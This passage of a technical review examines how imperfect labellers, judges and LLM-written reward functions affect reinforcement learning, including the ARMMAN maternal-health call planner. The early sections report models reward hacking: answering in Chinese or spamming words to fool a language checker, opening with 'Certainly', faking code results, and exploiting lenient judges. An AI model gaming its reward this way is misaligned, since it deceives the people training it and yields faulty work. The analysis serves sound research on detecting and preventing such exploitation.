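Asking the model several times at a higher temperature and averaging the answers would help only with errors that vary. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes a language-model judge's score as

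score = true reward + bias + noise

Averaging a model's answers reduces the noise but leaves the bias. For example, if a model wrongly outputs "yes" 70 percent of the time, the average of a hundred answers will still be "yes".

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random errors with systematic ones, which depend on some property of the answer, in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained language models to add and subtract long decimal numbers and added specific errors to an otherwise perfect checker. Random errors mostly slowed training, as did a rule that rejected every correct answer written in English. The rule rejected nearly all correct answers at first, but one model learned to answer in Chinese and another learned to confuse the language detector with repeated words.

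Wrong approvals did more lasting damage. When the checker approved any answer containing the word "Certainly", the model learned to begin its answers with it, and its arithmetic stopped improving too early. When the word was "python", the model wrote imitation computer code and made up the result. Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 0.6 percent in that case, compared with 85.6 percent with a perfect checker. "Certainly" did less harm because a model can say it and still calculate properly.

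Another checker accepted answers that were close to the right number. Egashira and colleagues then halved the accepted range by allowing errors on only one side of that number. The new checker made fewer mistakes at the start of training, but the result was worse, probably because the models learned to aim too high or too low. Choosing between the two checkers by their initial accuracy would therefore have meant choosing the wrong one.

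### When most labels are "no"

A labeller can also score well by giving the more common answer. For the versatile negotiating style, the supervised model answered "no" 96 percent of the time, while the true label was "no" about 70 percent of the time. A program that always answered "no" would have been about 70 percent accurate but would never have rewarded the agent.

Given these two percentages, the supervised model could have been only slightly useful. Out of 100 negotiations, it approved 4 and should have approved 30. If all 4 approvals were right, it was 74 percent accurate and recognised 4 of the 30 versatile negotiations. If all 4 were wrong, it was 66 percent accurate and recognised none. J is about 0.13 in the better case and slightly below 0 in the worse one, so an accuracy of around 70 percent doesn't show whether the model approved versatile negotiations at a higher rate than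 others.

For the same reason, two labellers with equal J can have very different accuracies. Suppose one labeller wrongly rejects 40 percent of good behaviour and wrongly approves 5 percent of bad behaviour, and another has the reverse rates. J is 0.55 for both. If 30 percent of the agent's behaviour is good, the first labeller is 84.5 percent accurate and the second 70.5 percent. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports training runs on programming tasks with these two pairs of error rates. The best average rewards, measured by correct tests, were 0.891 and 0.887. There seems to have been only one run for each pair, so this is at most weak evidence that J predicts the agent's performance better than labelling accuracy does.

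Reporting the two error rates separately avoids the problem. It also helps as the agent improves, because the share of good behaviour changes during training. A labeller that always outputs "yes" becomes perfectly accurate once the agent never fails, even though the agent learned nothing from it.

### Accuracy on the agent's own behaviour

During training, an agent's behaviour shifts towards whatever earns a reward, including anything the labeller wrongly approves, so errors that were rare in an initial test can become common. Kwon and colleagues measured labelling accuracy during training, which is better than using a fixed test set, but an average can still hide a decline. If the labels are all correct in the first half of training and 80 percent correct in the second, the average is 90 percent.

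Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied this in chatbot training. Their reward models gave scores to answers, and accuracy was the share of pairs of answers that a model ranked in the right order. A larger, high-quality reward model stood in for human preferences as the true reward. The table compares some of the reward functions they used:

| Reward function | Accuracy on the chatbot's own answers | Accuracy on answers from a public dataset | Reward variance |
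|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the chatbot's own answers | 0.660 | 0.630 | 0.630 |
| Trained on the public dataset | 0.587 | 0.762 | 0.314 |
| Perfect ranking, scores close together | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.111 |
| True reward | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.256 |

Reward models that did well on the public dataset but badly on the chatbot's own answers trained the chatbot poorly and tended to cause reward hacking. Someone choosing between the first two reward models by their results on the public dataset would pick the second.

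Reward variance, in the last column, measures how far apart the scores of the chatbot's likely answers are. The researchers proved that training is slow when this variance is low, however accurate the ranking. Their lower bound on the training time grows with the inverse cube root of the variance, so dividing the variance by 1,000 makes the bound ten times as long. In the experiment, the reward function with a perfect ranking but little variance raised the true reward more slowly than the less accurate ones did. During the first few passes through the data, training with one of the imperfect reward models worked better than training with the true reward. That advantage disappeared with longer training, because the true reward levelled off sooner with the imperfect model and sometimes fell.

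After one pass, reward variance correlated with the improvement in the true reward at 0.83, and a combination of variance and accuracy correlated at 0.94. Accuracy on the chatbot's own answers correlated at −0.28. The comparison covered only a handful of reward functions, including one that the researchers had designed to be accurate and slow, so the negative correlation doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful.

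The variance of a yes/no label is p(1 − p), where p is the share of the agent's episodes labelled "yes". The variance is 0.21 if 30 percent of episodes get a "yes", but only about 0.001 if one in a thousand does. A perfectly accurate labeller can therefore be nearly useless to an agent that almost never succeeds. The matrix-game agents didn't face this problem because they had only four options to try.

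The best reward function also depends on the agent being trained. Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four publicly available reward models, and the reward model that led to the highest true reward varied from one language model to another. A labeller's published accuracy is therefore a limited guide to how well the labeller will train a particular agent.

### Agents that exploit the labeller

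Language-model judges sometimes approve answers with no real content. An agent can stumble on such answers by chance and then produce them more and more often, because they are easy to produce and still earn a reward. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a small language model judged solutions to school mathematics problems. The scores it gave rose sharply, while accuracy on test problems peaked early.

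The flaw that an agent exploits first is not always the judge's worst one. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small language model with several judges and calculated, for each kind of worthless answer,

exposure = how often the model produces it × how often the judge approves it

For instance, a kind of answer that makes up 1 percent of the output and gets approval 90 percent of the time has an exposure of 0.9 percent. One that makes up 5 percent and gets approval 30 percent of the time has an exposure of 1.5 percent, so it is more likely to spread. In all 12 of the main runs where exploitation occurred, the model first exploited the kind of answer with the highest exposure. The judge's approval rate alone predicted which kind would be exploited first in only 6 of those runs.

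A judge's ordinary accuracy poorly predicted whether the model would exploit it. On hard problems, the model exploited a judge that was 97.9 percent accurate in all three runs, but exploited one that was 93.3 percent accurate in only one run. It never exploited a judge on easy problems, where honest answers also earned rewards and a false approval gave less of an advantage.

However, Lyu and colleagues first had to teach the model to produce worthless answers. The model almost never produced them on its own, and without this preparation it exploited nothing within 300 training steps. Errors can also be harmless on average. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined programming tests that passed some incorrect programs and found that training did not make those programs more common. Still, nearly half of the unearned reward went to programs with real bugs, and these were concentrated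 in certain tasks. A user who needs one of those tasks may therefore get a buggy program even when the average result is good.

The negotiating agents in Kwon and colleagues' study had little opportunity to exploit GPT-3 because they couldn't write free text. An agent that writes its own sentences can flatter the labeller or claim to have been considerate.

### Evaluation without a true reward

Measuring either accuracy requires a true reward, which a user who wants a "considerate" negotiator doesn't have. The usual substitute is human labels for a sample of episodes, but this works only if the sample resembles what the agent does. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports that one judge agreed with human labels 80 percent of the time on the small set its developers had used to adjust it, and 51.9 percent on the full set.

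Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring wrong approvals and wrong rejections separately, on the agent's own output, at both the start and the end of training. If time is short, it is probably best to check the approved episodes first, since wrong approvals are the errors the agent can exploit. Small samples give only rough estimates. If people check 100 approved episodes and find 10 that should have failed, the true share of wrong approvals could plausibly be from about 5 to 18 percent.

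A second language model is a cheaper but weaker check. According to one study in Gupta and Joshi's review, nine leading judge models made such similar errors that their combined votes were worth about two independent ones. In another study, the trained models' answers also misled the judge the researchers used as the standard.

Some labelling errors can be detected without human labels. All four social objectives treat the players alike, so swapping their payoffs should not change whether an outcome qualifies. If a labeller approves payoffs of 1, 3 and rejects 3, 1 in Chicken, one answer must be wrong. Reordering the options provides a similar test. Passing these tests is only weak evidence of accuracy, because a labeller that always answers "yes" would pass too.

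People can also judge the trained agent directly, as in Kwon and colleagues' pilot study. Users' ratings are the closest available substitute for agent accuracy, and they can reveal failures that the labels missed. But they can't show whether a poor result came from bad labels or from a game that was hard to learn. Simple counts, such as the share of repeated moves or failed deals, help a little with this.

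Finally, a trusted check can be used during training. Egashira and colleagues replaced their faulty checker with a perfect one every tenth step, which mostly kept models from getting stuck at a mediocre level. To prevent a complete collapse, they had to use the perfect checker every second step. Even then, the models usually kept the habit that the faulty checker rewarded and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic. If people checked every tenth step of a 500-step run with 256 answers per step, they would have to judge 12,800 answers.

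## Reward functions written as code

Unlike 12,800 answers, a one-line reward program is short enough for most users to check with a little help. A language model's first attempt at reward code is often poor, so researchers usually have the model revise it. In each round, the model writes a few candidate programs, an agent trains on each one, and a summary of the results goes into the next prompt.

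The method comes from robotics. In *Eureka* (2023), a language model reads a task description and the source code of a simulated environment, then writes a batch of reward functions. A user-supplied fitness function scores each one, and the model builds on the best. Revision matters because the first program may not run or may train a poor agent. *Text2Reward* (2023) reports that generated programs matched or outperformed expert-written ones on 13 of 17 robot manipulation tasks. These programs give dense rewards, meaning rewards at every step instead of only at the end, and human feedback improved the programs further.

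The fitness function in *Eureka* serves much the same purpose as a true reward, and someone with a social objective usually doesn't have such a function. In *A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks*, Behari, Zhang and colleagues (2024) designed a loop that works without one and tested it on a simulation of a health programme in India.

### Who gets a phone call

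The Indian non-profit ARMMAN sends automated voice messages with health advice to pregnant women and new mothers, about 90 percent of whom live below the World Bank's poverty line. Roughly 22 percent drop out within three months. Health workers phone some of the women each week to answer questions and encourage them to keep listening, but there are far more women than they can call.

Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *Decisions and Deployment*, describe how researchers model this choice as a restless bandit. Each mother is an "arm", a term borrowed from slot machines. Her state s is 1 in a week when she listens to at least one message for more than 30 seconds, and 0 otherwise. The bandit is "restless" because her state can change whether or not anyone calls her. Four probabilities describe her behaviour: the chance that she listens next week, from either state, with or without a call.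 If the workers can make K calls a week, the planner's problem is to

maximise E[ sum over weeks t and mothers i of γᵗ R(sᵢ) ], with at most K calls each week

The usual reward function is R(s) = s, so every mother who listens counts equally.

Nobody can compute the best schedule exactly for thousands of mothers. The standard shortcut gives each mother a priority score called the Whittle index. If the planner earned a bonus for not calling a mother this week, her index would be the smallest bonus that made not calling her as good as calling her. The workers call the K mothers with the highest indices.

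As a simplified example, suppose only next week counts. A call would raise one mother's chance of listening from 0.90 to 0.95 and another's from 0.20 to 0.60. Their indices are 0.05 and 0.40, so the second mother gets the call. If a new reward function makes the first mother's listening worth 2.1 and the second's worth 0.1, the indices become 0.105 and 0.04. The first mother then gets the call, even though it would raise her chance of listening by much less. Any reward function that favours a group involves this kind of trade-off.

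The system has worked well in practice with the usual reward. ARMMAN has used it since April 2022, and it has served more than 350,000 mothers. In a seven-week trial with 23,003 mothers, it reduced the cumulative loss of listeners by 32 percent compared with making no calls. Calling mothers in rotation reduced it by only 5.2 percent, which could easily have been due to chance. In a second trial, with 9,000 mothers, a version trained to predict the four probabilities as accurately as possible cut the loss by 10 percent, while a version trained directly to produce good call schedules cut it by 31 percent.

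Listening is itself a proxy for better health. Verma and colleagues test this proxy with a survey of mothers three months after their due dates. Mothers whom the system had picked and workers had called scored an average of 0.31 for still taking calcium pills, compared with 0.24 for similar mothers who got no call.

The usual reward does not account for priorities. If ARMMAN wants to favour a disadvantaged group, for example when it starts work in a new region, somebody has to rewrite the reward function.

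### The revision loop

Behari and colleagues gave this task to Gemini Pro, a language model from Google. Their loop has four steps:

1. **Proposal.** The prompt contains a command in plain English, a list of the mothers' recorded features (such as age bracket, language, education, income and preferred call time) and some notes on syntax. Gemini writes one-line Python reward functions and explains them.
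2. **Simulation.** For each candidate, a small neural network learns in simulation which mothers to call.
3. **Summary.** A program runs each trained policy and adds up the weeks in which mothers listened. It then reports what share of that total came from each age bracket, income bracket and so on.
4. **Selection.** Gemini reads the summaries and picks the candidate that best fits the command. The winner goes into the prompt for the next round.

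The experiment used two rounds with two candidates each. It used the true reward only to evaluate the final policy.

One command was "While still prioritizing all, slightly focus on the oldest by age distribution." In a printed example, the first candidate reward function gave extra reward for mothers aged 31 to 60, and the second for those aged 41 to 60. Mothers aged 51 to 60, the oldest bracket, accounted for 28.2 percent of the listening under the first and 31.7 percent under the second. Gemini chose the second, which is also closer to the true reward.

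The summary gives shares but omits the total. Suppose the oldest mothers listen for 30 weeks in all and the others for 70. If a bad policy cuts the others' listening to 50 weeks and leaves the oldest mothers' unchanged, the oldest mothers' share rises from 30 to 37.5 percent. This would appear as an improvement in the summary Gemini receives, although nobody is better off. The equality reward had the same weakness, since the crash in Chicken satisfied it.

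### A generated function beside the true one

The table below shows the true reward for that command and two functions that Gemini wrote for it. The last column compares the reward when a mother in the oldest age bracket listens for one week with the reward when anyone else does.

| | Reward function | Oldest : others |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.1s + 2s × oldest | 21 : 1 |
| Generated, without revision | 0.6s + 0.4s × oldest | 1.67 : 1 |
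| Generated, with revision | s + 0.2s × oldest | 1.2 : 1 |

Only the ratio of the weights matters, because multiplying a whole reward function by a positive number doesn't change the best policy. Gemini found the right feature, but its ratio is 1.2 to 1, while the true ratio is 21 to 1. However, the command asked for a slight focus, and Gemini's ratio seems a much better reading of "slight". The command is ambiguous, and the true reward may not be the best reading of it.

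All 16 true rewards in the experiment have this form, 0.1s plus 2s for the favoured group. The worked example in the prompt that Behari and colleagues printed has the same form and the same two numbers, so a model that copied it would only need to fill in the features. The experiment is therefore a better test of Gemini's choice of features than of its choice of weights.

The researchers argue theoretically that a language model could also find the weights. Their argument supposes that the model already knows the relevant features and tries weights on a grid such as 0.1, 1 and 10, changing one weight at a time and keeping each change that improves the summary. They prove that a transformer, the type of network behind language models, can carry out this search, and that the number of trials grows only with the number of relevant features times the size of the grid. The proof assumes that moving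 the weights closer to the true ones never makes the outcome look worse. This can't hold exactly, because multiplying every weight by ten takes them far from the true ones without changing the policy, so some closer weights must do worse. Four candidates are also too few for much of a search.

### The results

The simulation used anonymised data on 7,668 mothers from a seven-week study in 2022. Behari and colleagues estimated each mother's probabilities from her record, then tested 16 commands with 200 random seeds each, drawing a new group of 48 mothers for every seed. Gemini's functions did not affect which real mothers got calls.

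The measure was mean normalised reward. After training a policy on some reward function, the researchers let it run and scored the result with the true reward. They then rescaled the score:

normalised reward = (R − R_random) / (R_true − R_random)

R is the policy's score, R_random is the score from calling mothers at random, and R_true is the score of a policy trained on the true reward. If random calls score 50, the true reward's policy scores 60 and a candidate's policy scores 58, the normalised reward is 8/10, or 0.8. These are the averages over the 16 commands:

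| Policy | Mean normalised reward |
|---|---|
| No calls | −0.06 |
| Random calls | 0 |
| Trained on the default reward, s | 0.57 |
| Trained on generated code, without revision | 0.87 |
| Trained on generated code, with revision | 0.93 |
| Trained on the true reward | 1 |

(The individual results in the paper's appendix average slightly less, 0.85 and 0.92.)

The fairest comparison for the generated functions is the default, which ignores the command but still closes more than half the gap between random calls and the true reward. With revision, the generated functions beat the default on all 16 commands. Random calls were barely better than making no calls, much as calling in rotation had been in the field trial.

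Revision significantly improved 8 of the 16 results. The largest gain, from 0.67 to 0.90, came on a command to favour women who were registered at an NGO and preferred evening calls. Revision also made some results worse. The score fell from 1.00 to 0.92 for a command to focus on both the youngest and the oldest mothers. The first attempt already had the highest possible score, but the loop has no true reward to check against, so it can't detect when to stop.

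Small differences in score between commands mean little. Two of the 16 commands have the same true reward, and the default policy doesn't depend on the command, so it should score the same on both, but it scored 0.50 on one and 0.64 on the other.

### The "technically challenged" command

The researchers also checked which features the programs used. Precision is the share of a program's features that also appear in the true reward, and recall is the share of the true reward's features that the program includes. The candidate that favoured mothers aged 31 to 60 used three age brackets, one of which was the true reward's only feature, so its precision was 1/3 and its recall was 1.

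Some commands name the relevant feature outright, such as the one about Hindi speakers, for which recall was perfect. In the hardest command, Behari and colleagues asked Gemini to infer which mothers might be at risk because of technical problems in reaching their phones. They had in mind women whose phone belongs to their husband or family, but Gemini's programs included illiteracy, a preference for evening calls, age and speaking Gujarati. Precision was 0.04 at first and 0.06 after revision. The researchers conclude that a person may have to clarify commands like this one.

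But the normalised reward for this command was 0.79 without revision and 0.92 with it. A program can apparently do well even when almost all of its features are wrong. The researchers suggest that Gemini found substitutes that correlate with the right features. That may be one reason, but there are others.

The default reward, which uses no features, already scored 0.64. Precision also counts harmless extra conditions as errors. One revised program favoured women who used their husband's phone and had registered through ARMMAN, an NGO or a public health centre. Every woman in the printed samples had registered through one of the three, so the registration condition excluded none of them.

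The choice of function may also have hardly mattered for some groups of mothers. In the printed example for this command, one candidate favoured women aged 31 to 50 who used someone else's phone, while the other mostly rewarded being under 31. Yet women without their own phone accounted for 65.3 percent of the listening under the first and 66.2 percent under the second. Gemini chose the second. The researchers count this as a mistake because of the function's features, although its outcome was marginally closer to what they wanted.

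A clearly worded command also led to poor features. The other command with the same true reward was a plain request for a slight preference for women who don't own their phone, yet recall was still only 0.17 after revision, while the normalised reward was 0.97. So a normalised reward near 1 doesn't show that the program implements the command. The program may have scored well only because of who happened to be in the simulated population, and one that rewards youth could do badly in a region where the women who share a phone are mainly older.

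### Later versions

Xiong and Tambe (2025), in *VORTEX*, argue that replacing the whole reward function puts the programme's original goal at risk. Their language model writes only a bonus, which the planner adds to the existing reward. The feedback after each round covers both the original goal and the preference. In their illustrative example, the original reward fell from 82.4 to 80.7 while the preferred group's coverage rose from 22 to 27.5 percent. Reporting the original reward would reveal a policy that raised the group's share by losing everyone else, which the earlier summaries could miss.

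Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) address cost and privacy in *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*. Non-profits often can't send sensitive data to a commercial model, so the researchers trained Phi-3 Mini, an open model with 3.8 billion parameters, to write good reward functions at the first attempt. GPT-4o mini supplied the training data by comparing 9,500 pairs of functions and their simulated outcomes. The researchers then tested the trained model on a simulated population of 2,100 mothers with 210 calls a week.

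Policies from the small model's functions earned up to 5,905 points under the true reward, while the original loop, now with Gemini 2.0, earned 6,073. The size of that gap is hard to judge without figures for random calls or the default reward. The small model is faster because the loop simulates the whole population for every candidate, so the loop's running time grows in proportion to the number of mothers, while the small model takes the same time for any population. Surprisingly, the small model's results improved when the researchers deliberately corrupted some of the training data. They suspect that the data were already so noisy that a little more noise kept the model from learning accidental patterns.

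Health workers may eventually use such systems themselves. *PRIORITY2REWARD*, by Verma, Nguyen and colleagues, presents an application that turns health workers' stated priorities into reward functions, again in simulation. *Decisions and Deployment*, the April 2026 review of the ARMMAN project, mentions steering by language model only as a line of research, and all the project's field trials used the fixed reward. *Health Facility Location in Ethiopia* (2026) calls translating advice into numbers a practical bottleneck, because writing a precise reward formula for nuanced advice can take a lot of work and expertise.

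### Code compared with labels

Reward code takes less computation per episode than querying a language model for each reward. In the ARMMAN simulation, training on one candidate took 500 steps for each of 48 mothers, or 24,000 rewards. A program calculates these with very little computation, and the whole loop needs only about six queries to the language model. A labeller that was queried at every step would need 24,000 queries per candidate. Saving its answers would reduce this to 96, since each mother has only two states, but new mothers would need new labels, whereas the program can already calculate their rewards.

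Reward code takes little compute to run, but writing it may require an expensive model. Recognising success is often easier than writing a formula for it. *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (2024) compared reward code with labels from a language model on tasks such as controlling a robot arm. The code matched labels from a small open model only when one of the best commercial models wrote it with the help of expert demonstrations or specialist knowledge.

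The greatest advantage of code is that people can read it. Anyone who looks at 0.1s + 2s × oldest can see the ratio of 21 to 1 and ask whether that is what "slightly" means. GPT-3's labels gave no such view of the rule behind them. But readers have to know what to look for. Kim and colleagues print this function for a command to prioritise women who prefer midday calls and are registered at an NGO:

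s + 3 × (midday and NGO)

The reward function looks reasonable, but as printed it gives the same best policy as the default reward. The planner receives 4 points when a woman in the favoured group listens and 3 when she doesn't, compared with 1 and 0 for anyone else. Getting either to listen therefore adds 1 point, because the 3 extra points arrive whatever the planner does. To have any effect, the bonus would have to be 3s instead of 3, so that it depended on whether she listens. The printed line may be shorthand for that, but if it is the real program, the command did not change the best policy. A simulation would reveal this sooner than reading the code would, so there is good reason to do both.

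Code can also easily give graded rewards, such as a sum, a gap or a percentage, whereas a labeller has to estimate a score. A program returns the same reward for the same input every time. The reward can still be wrong, though, and an agent can exploit a flaw in a formula as easily as a flaw in a judge.

Labels are better than code for rewarding behaviour that is hard to express as a formula. A program can only use recorded data, and no recorded variable measures whether a negotiator was considerate. A language model asked to write code that rewards considerateness would have to count something else, such as concessions or uses of the word "please", and the agent would learn to produce those.

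### Is a language model necessary?

When the payoffs are known, two of the four social objectives take one line each:

total welfare = u₁ + u₂

Rawlsian fairness = min(u₁, u₂)

Equality also takes one line of code, and Pareto-optimality takes a short loop over the other outcomes. These programs make no mistakes and cost nothing to run, while GPT-3's labels for the same games had an accuracy of 0.61. The objection to using a language model in such games is correct, because anyone with a payoff table can apply the objectives without one. Kwon and colleagues' matrix-game experiment tested whether GPT-3 understood the objectives.

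The objection also applies to much of the ARMMAN experiment, because all 16 true rewards fit on one line. A form with a tick box for Hindi speakers and a slider for the weight could replace a command to favour them, and nobody would have to decide how much "slightly" means.

A language model is more useful when the hard part is connecting words with data. One command asked for a slight emphasis on women who probably work early in the morning and late at night. No tick box says that, and somebody has to guess from the preferred call times. The researchers' true reward favours women who prefer calls between 8:30 and 10:30 in the morning or between 12:30 and 3:30 in the afternoon, but one could easily defend other hours. Gemini's programs scored 0.87 on this command after revision, with a precision of 0.42. So the model helps most on the commands where the right answer is least certain, and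 there the user most needs to read the program. (If a command contains several requests that conflict, the user also has to choose among reward functions that each satisfy some of them.)

In robotics, a language model can also suggest rewards for the steps towards a goal that an agent would rarely reach by chance. If the payoffs are unknown because they depend on how someone experienced a conversation, a formula cannot add them up.

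Even a known formula has to fit the planner's format. In the ARMMAN system, the reward function takes one mother's state and features at a time, and the planner adds up the results. Every function Gemini can write is therefore a weighted form of total welfare. Such a function can't express Rawlsian fairness between groups, because the minimum of several groups' listening rates isn't a sum over individual mothers. A user who asked for Rawlsian fairness would probably get a function that gives extra weight to the group that listened least when the function was written. This would help that group at first, but the weight would stay the same after the group had caught up and another had fallen behind.

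## When objectives conflict

Users often ask for two things at once. A health worker might want the ARMMAN planner to prioritise both older mothers and mothers with low incomes. The number of weekly calls is limited, so extra calls for one group usually leave fewer for the other. In *Balancing Act*, Verma and colleagues gave requests like this to the revision loop from the previous section, in which Gemini Pro both writes the reward functions and chooses among them. Its choices were hard to predict. For one request it chose a function that clearly favoured one group, and for another it chose a function that was worse for both groups than another candidate in the pool.

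A reward function can also affect people whom the request doesn't mention. When the request was to prioritise mothers with low incomes, those mothers listened more but highly educated mothers listened less. Verma and colleagues call this an unintended utility shift, and it can happen whenever features such as income and education are correlated. A health worker who is thinking about income may never notice it.

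### Taking the choice away from the language model

Verma and colleagues' alternative, the Social Choice Language Model, still has Gemini write the reward functions, but a fixed rule makes the final choice:

1. Gemini writes four reward functions in each of five rounds, and the program keeps all 20.
2. A scorer rates every function against every clause of the request, such as "prioritise older mothers".
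3. A social welfare function picks the winner from these scores. The user chooses whether it maximises their sum (utilitarian), their product (Nash) or the smallest score (egalitarian).

Rules like these normally combine the preferences of voters. Here the clauses are the voters and the reward functions are the candidates.

The two kinds of scorer are a simulator and Gemini. The simulator scorer first uses the original loop to write a separate reward function for each clause. It then simulates the policy that a candidate produces and adds up the rewards under the clause's function. The score is the proportional change from the default reward, so a rise from 50 to 56 scores 0.12. The Gemini scorer reads the clause, the candidate and a summary of the candidate's simulated results, then gives a rating from 1 to 5.

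Suppose the simulator gives three candidates these scores, in percent:

| Reward function | Older mothers | Low-income mothers | Sum | Smallest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 30 | 4 | 34 | 4 |
| G | 12 | 14 | 26 | 12 |
| H | 10 | 3 | 13 | 3 |

The utilitarian rule picks F and the egalitarian rule picks G. The Nash rule also picks G, because 12 × 14 is 168 and 30 × 4 is 120. H is worse than F and G for both groups, so none of the rules picks it. The user can give the clauses different weights. If the low-income clause counts double, the sums for F and G become 38 and 40, and the utilitarian rule picks G.

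Scoring can also expose plain mistakes. In one example, Gemini was asked to focus on young mothers, but its function rewarded listening only by mothers with a 6th- to 9th-grade education. A simulation would probably show that this did little for young mothers. However, Gemini also writes the functions that define the clauses, and if it made the same mistake there, the wrong candidate would get the top score. Verma and colleagues acknowledge that the simulator scorer can do badly when it lacks a good function for a clause.

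### Results for two-part requests

The main experiment used 12 two-part requests about age, income and education. The researchers ran each one on 15 simulated populations of 2,100 mothers, with 210 calls a week for 12 weeks. Each mother's chance of listening without a call came from ARMMAN's records. Real calls were too rare to give reliable estimates of their effect, so the results depend partly on effects that the researchers generated artificially from age, income and education.

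The requests didn't define "old" or "low income", so the evaluation counted only mothers in the highest or lowest bracket. The table shows the average change in their listening, in percent, compared with the default reward:

| Method | Sum of both groups' changes | Change for the group that did worse |
|---|---|---|
| One query to Gemini | −0.9 | −7.3 |
| Original loop | 6.2 | −5.3 |
| Original loop with examples of how to choose | 4.3 | −5.0 |
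| Simulator scores, utilitarian | 21.5 | 2.2 |
| Simulator scores, Nash | 20.6 | 2.1 |
| Simulator scores, egalitarian | 11.5 | 2.1 |
| Gemini's scores, utilitarian | 8.7 | −6.5 |
| Gemini's scores, Nash | −0.7 | −9.9 |
| Gemini's scores, egalitarian | 8.2 | −1.6 |

With simulator scores, all three rules did much better than the original loop, and even the group that did worse gained a little on average. Giving Gemini examples of how to choose didn't help much, so a poor prompt was probably not the only problem.

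The egalitarian rule reduced the sum by 10 points without doing any better for the worse-served group. But when the researchers defined the groups more broadly, as the top or bottom two brackets, the worse-served group gained 0.3 percent under the egalitarian rule and lost 1.2 percent under the utilitarian one. One possible reason for the difference is that Gemini's functions for the clauses used broader groups than the main evaluation, so the rule was balancing the interests of slightly different people.

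Verma and colleagues write that Gemini's scores were weaker than the simulator's but still beat all three baselines. Their detailed figures for the ARMMAN data only partly support this. With the utilitarian rule, the worse-served group lost more than under the original loop, and with the Nash rule both measures were worse. The simulator seems to matter at least as much as the social welfare function.

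### Clauses against side effects

A user who worries about unintended shifts can add a clause such as "do not change the distribution of listening by education". The scorer then compares the distributions under the default and new reward functions using the earth mover's distance, which is the amount that has to move multiplied by how far it moves. Suppose three education brackets account for 50, 30 and 20 percent of all listening by default, and for 60, 30 and 10 percent under the new function. A tenth of the total has moved two brackets, so the distance is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2.

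The researchers added such clauses for every feature that a request left out. This time they used the 12 two-part requests and 6 single ones, with simulator scores and the utilitarian rule:

| Method | Summed gain for prioritised groups | Unintended shift |
|---|---|---|
| Original loop, request only | 6.8% | 0.302 |
| Original loop, with clauses against side effects | −0.3% | 0.276 |
| Social Choice Language Model, request only | 13.1% | 0.316 |
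| Social Choice Language Model, with clauses against side effects | 15.4% | 0.099 |

Adding clauses that asked Gemini to avoid side effects eliminated the gains and hardly reduced the shift. With the separate rule, the same clauses reduced the shift by more than two thirds.

The gain unexpectedly rose from 13.1 to 15.4 percent. If both versions had chosen from the same pool using the measure in the table, extra clauses could only have lowered the gain or left it unchanged. The rise may be due to chance or to the difference between the scores used to select a function and the measure used to evaluate it.

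Differences in scale between the scores may also explain some of the drop in the shift. The researchers rescale the scores for side effects so that the best function in the pool gets 1 and the worst gets 0. The score for a prioritised group is a relative change, such as 0.12. The utilitarian rule adds these numbers together, so a clause against side effects can easily outweigh the request. The choice of scale therefore needs justification, as it does with payoffs.

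Prioritising certain groups also reduced total listening. When the only request was to prioritise these groups, the Social Choice Language Model's choices lowered total listening by 5.4 percent compared with the default reward. Adding a request for high total listening cut this loss to 3.9 percent, but the prioritised groups' gain fell to 8.9 percent.

### How much scoring errors can cost

Verma and colleagues prove a limit on the damage from inaccurate scores. Suppose every noisy score lies between α times the true score and 1/α times the true score, where α is at most 1. Let B be the best reward function by the true scores and C the one that wins by the noisy scores. W is the p-mean of the true scores and W̃ the p-mean of the noisy ones. A p-mean never falls when scores rise, and it doubles when they all double, so the limits on the scores also hold for W̃. Then:

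W(C) ≥ α W̃(C), because W̃(C) is at most W(C)/α

α W̃(C) ≥ α W̃(B), because C wins by the noisy scores

α W̃(B) ≥ α² W(B), because W̃(B) is at least α W(B)

The relative regret is the share of the best possible welfare that the user loses, (W(B) − W(C)) / W(B). The three lines show that it is at most 1 − α², or 19 percent if α is 0.9. This worst case can occur. If B is truly worth 100 and C is worth 81, noisy scores of 90 for both are within the limits, and C may win the tie.

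Ratings from 1 to 5 allow larger errors. If Gemini gives a 2 where the true score is 3, α is about 0.67 and the limit rises to 56 percent. The bound also compares C only with the other functions in the pool, so C can satisfy it even if all 20 are poor.

### Negative scores

The proof and the definition of the p-mean require strictly positive scores. But the simulator's scores are changes relative to the default, so a reward function that harms a group gets a negative score for that group. Negative scores were probably common, since the worse-served group did worse on average than under the default with six of the nine methods tested.

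The sum and the minimum still rank negative scores sensibly, but the product doesn't. A function that scores −20 on both clauses harms both groups, yet its product is 400, which is higher than the product for F or G. The paper doesn't appear to explain how the researchers dealt with this.

An easy fix is to add 1 to each relative change, so that 30 percent becomes 1.30 and −20 percent becomes 0.80. The utilitarian and egalitarian choices stay the same, but the Nash choice can change. F now has a product of 1.35 (1.30 × 1.04) and G has 1.28 (1.12 × 1.14), so F becomes the Nash choice. When the changes are small, the product is close to 1 plus their sum, so the Nash rule becomes nearly utilitarian. If Verma and colleagues' program used ratios of this kind, this would explain why they found such similar results for the two rules.

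The repair makes the regret bound less reassuring. F's average is now 1.17, and even with α at 0.9 the bound allows a choice that scores 19 percent less, or 0.95. The default reward scores 1, so that choice would be worse than changing nothing.

### Fair to clauses, not to people

The egalitarian rule favours the clause with the smallest relative gain, which may not be the clause about the worst-off group. Suppose a call programme raises one group's listening rate from 80 to 82 percent and another's from 20 to 24 percent. The relative gains are 2.5 and 20 percent, so the rule favours the first group. Rawlsian fairness would compare the final rates, 82 and 24 percent, and favour the second.

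A rule that adds percentage changes also strongly favors giving calls to small groups. In one of the printed simulations, mothers aged 51 to 60 accounted for about 12 units of listening and those aged 21 to 30 for about 469. Another 12 units would double the older group's total but raise the younger group's by less than 3 percent.

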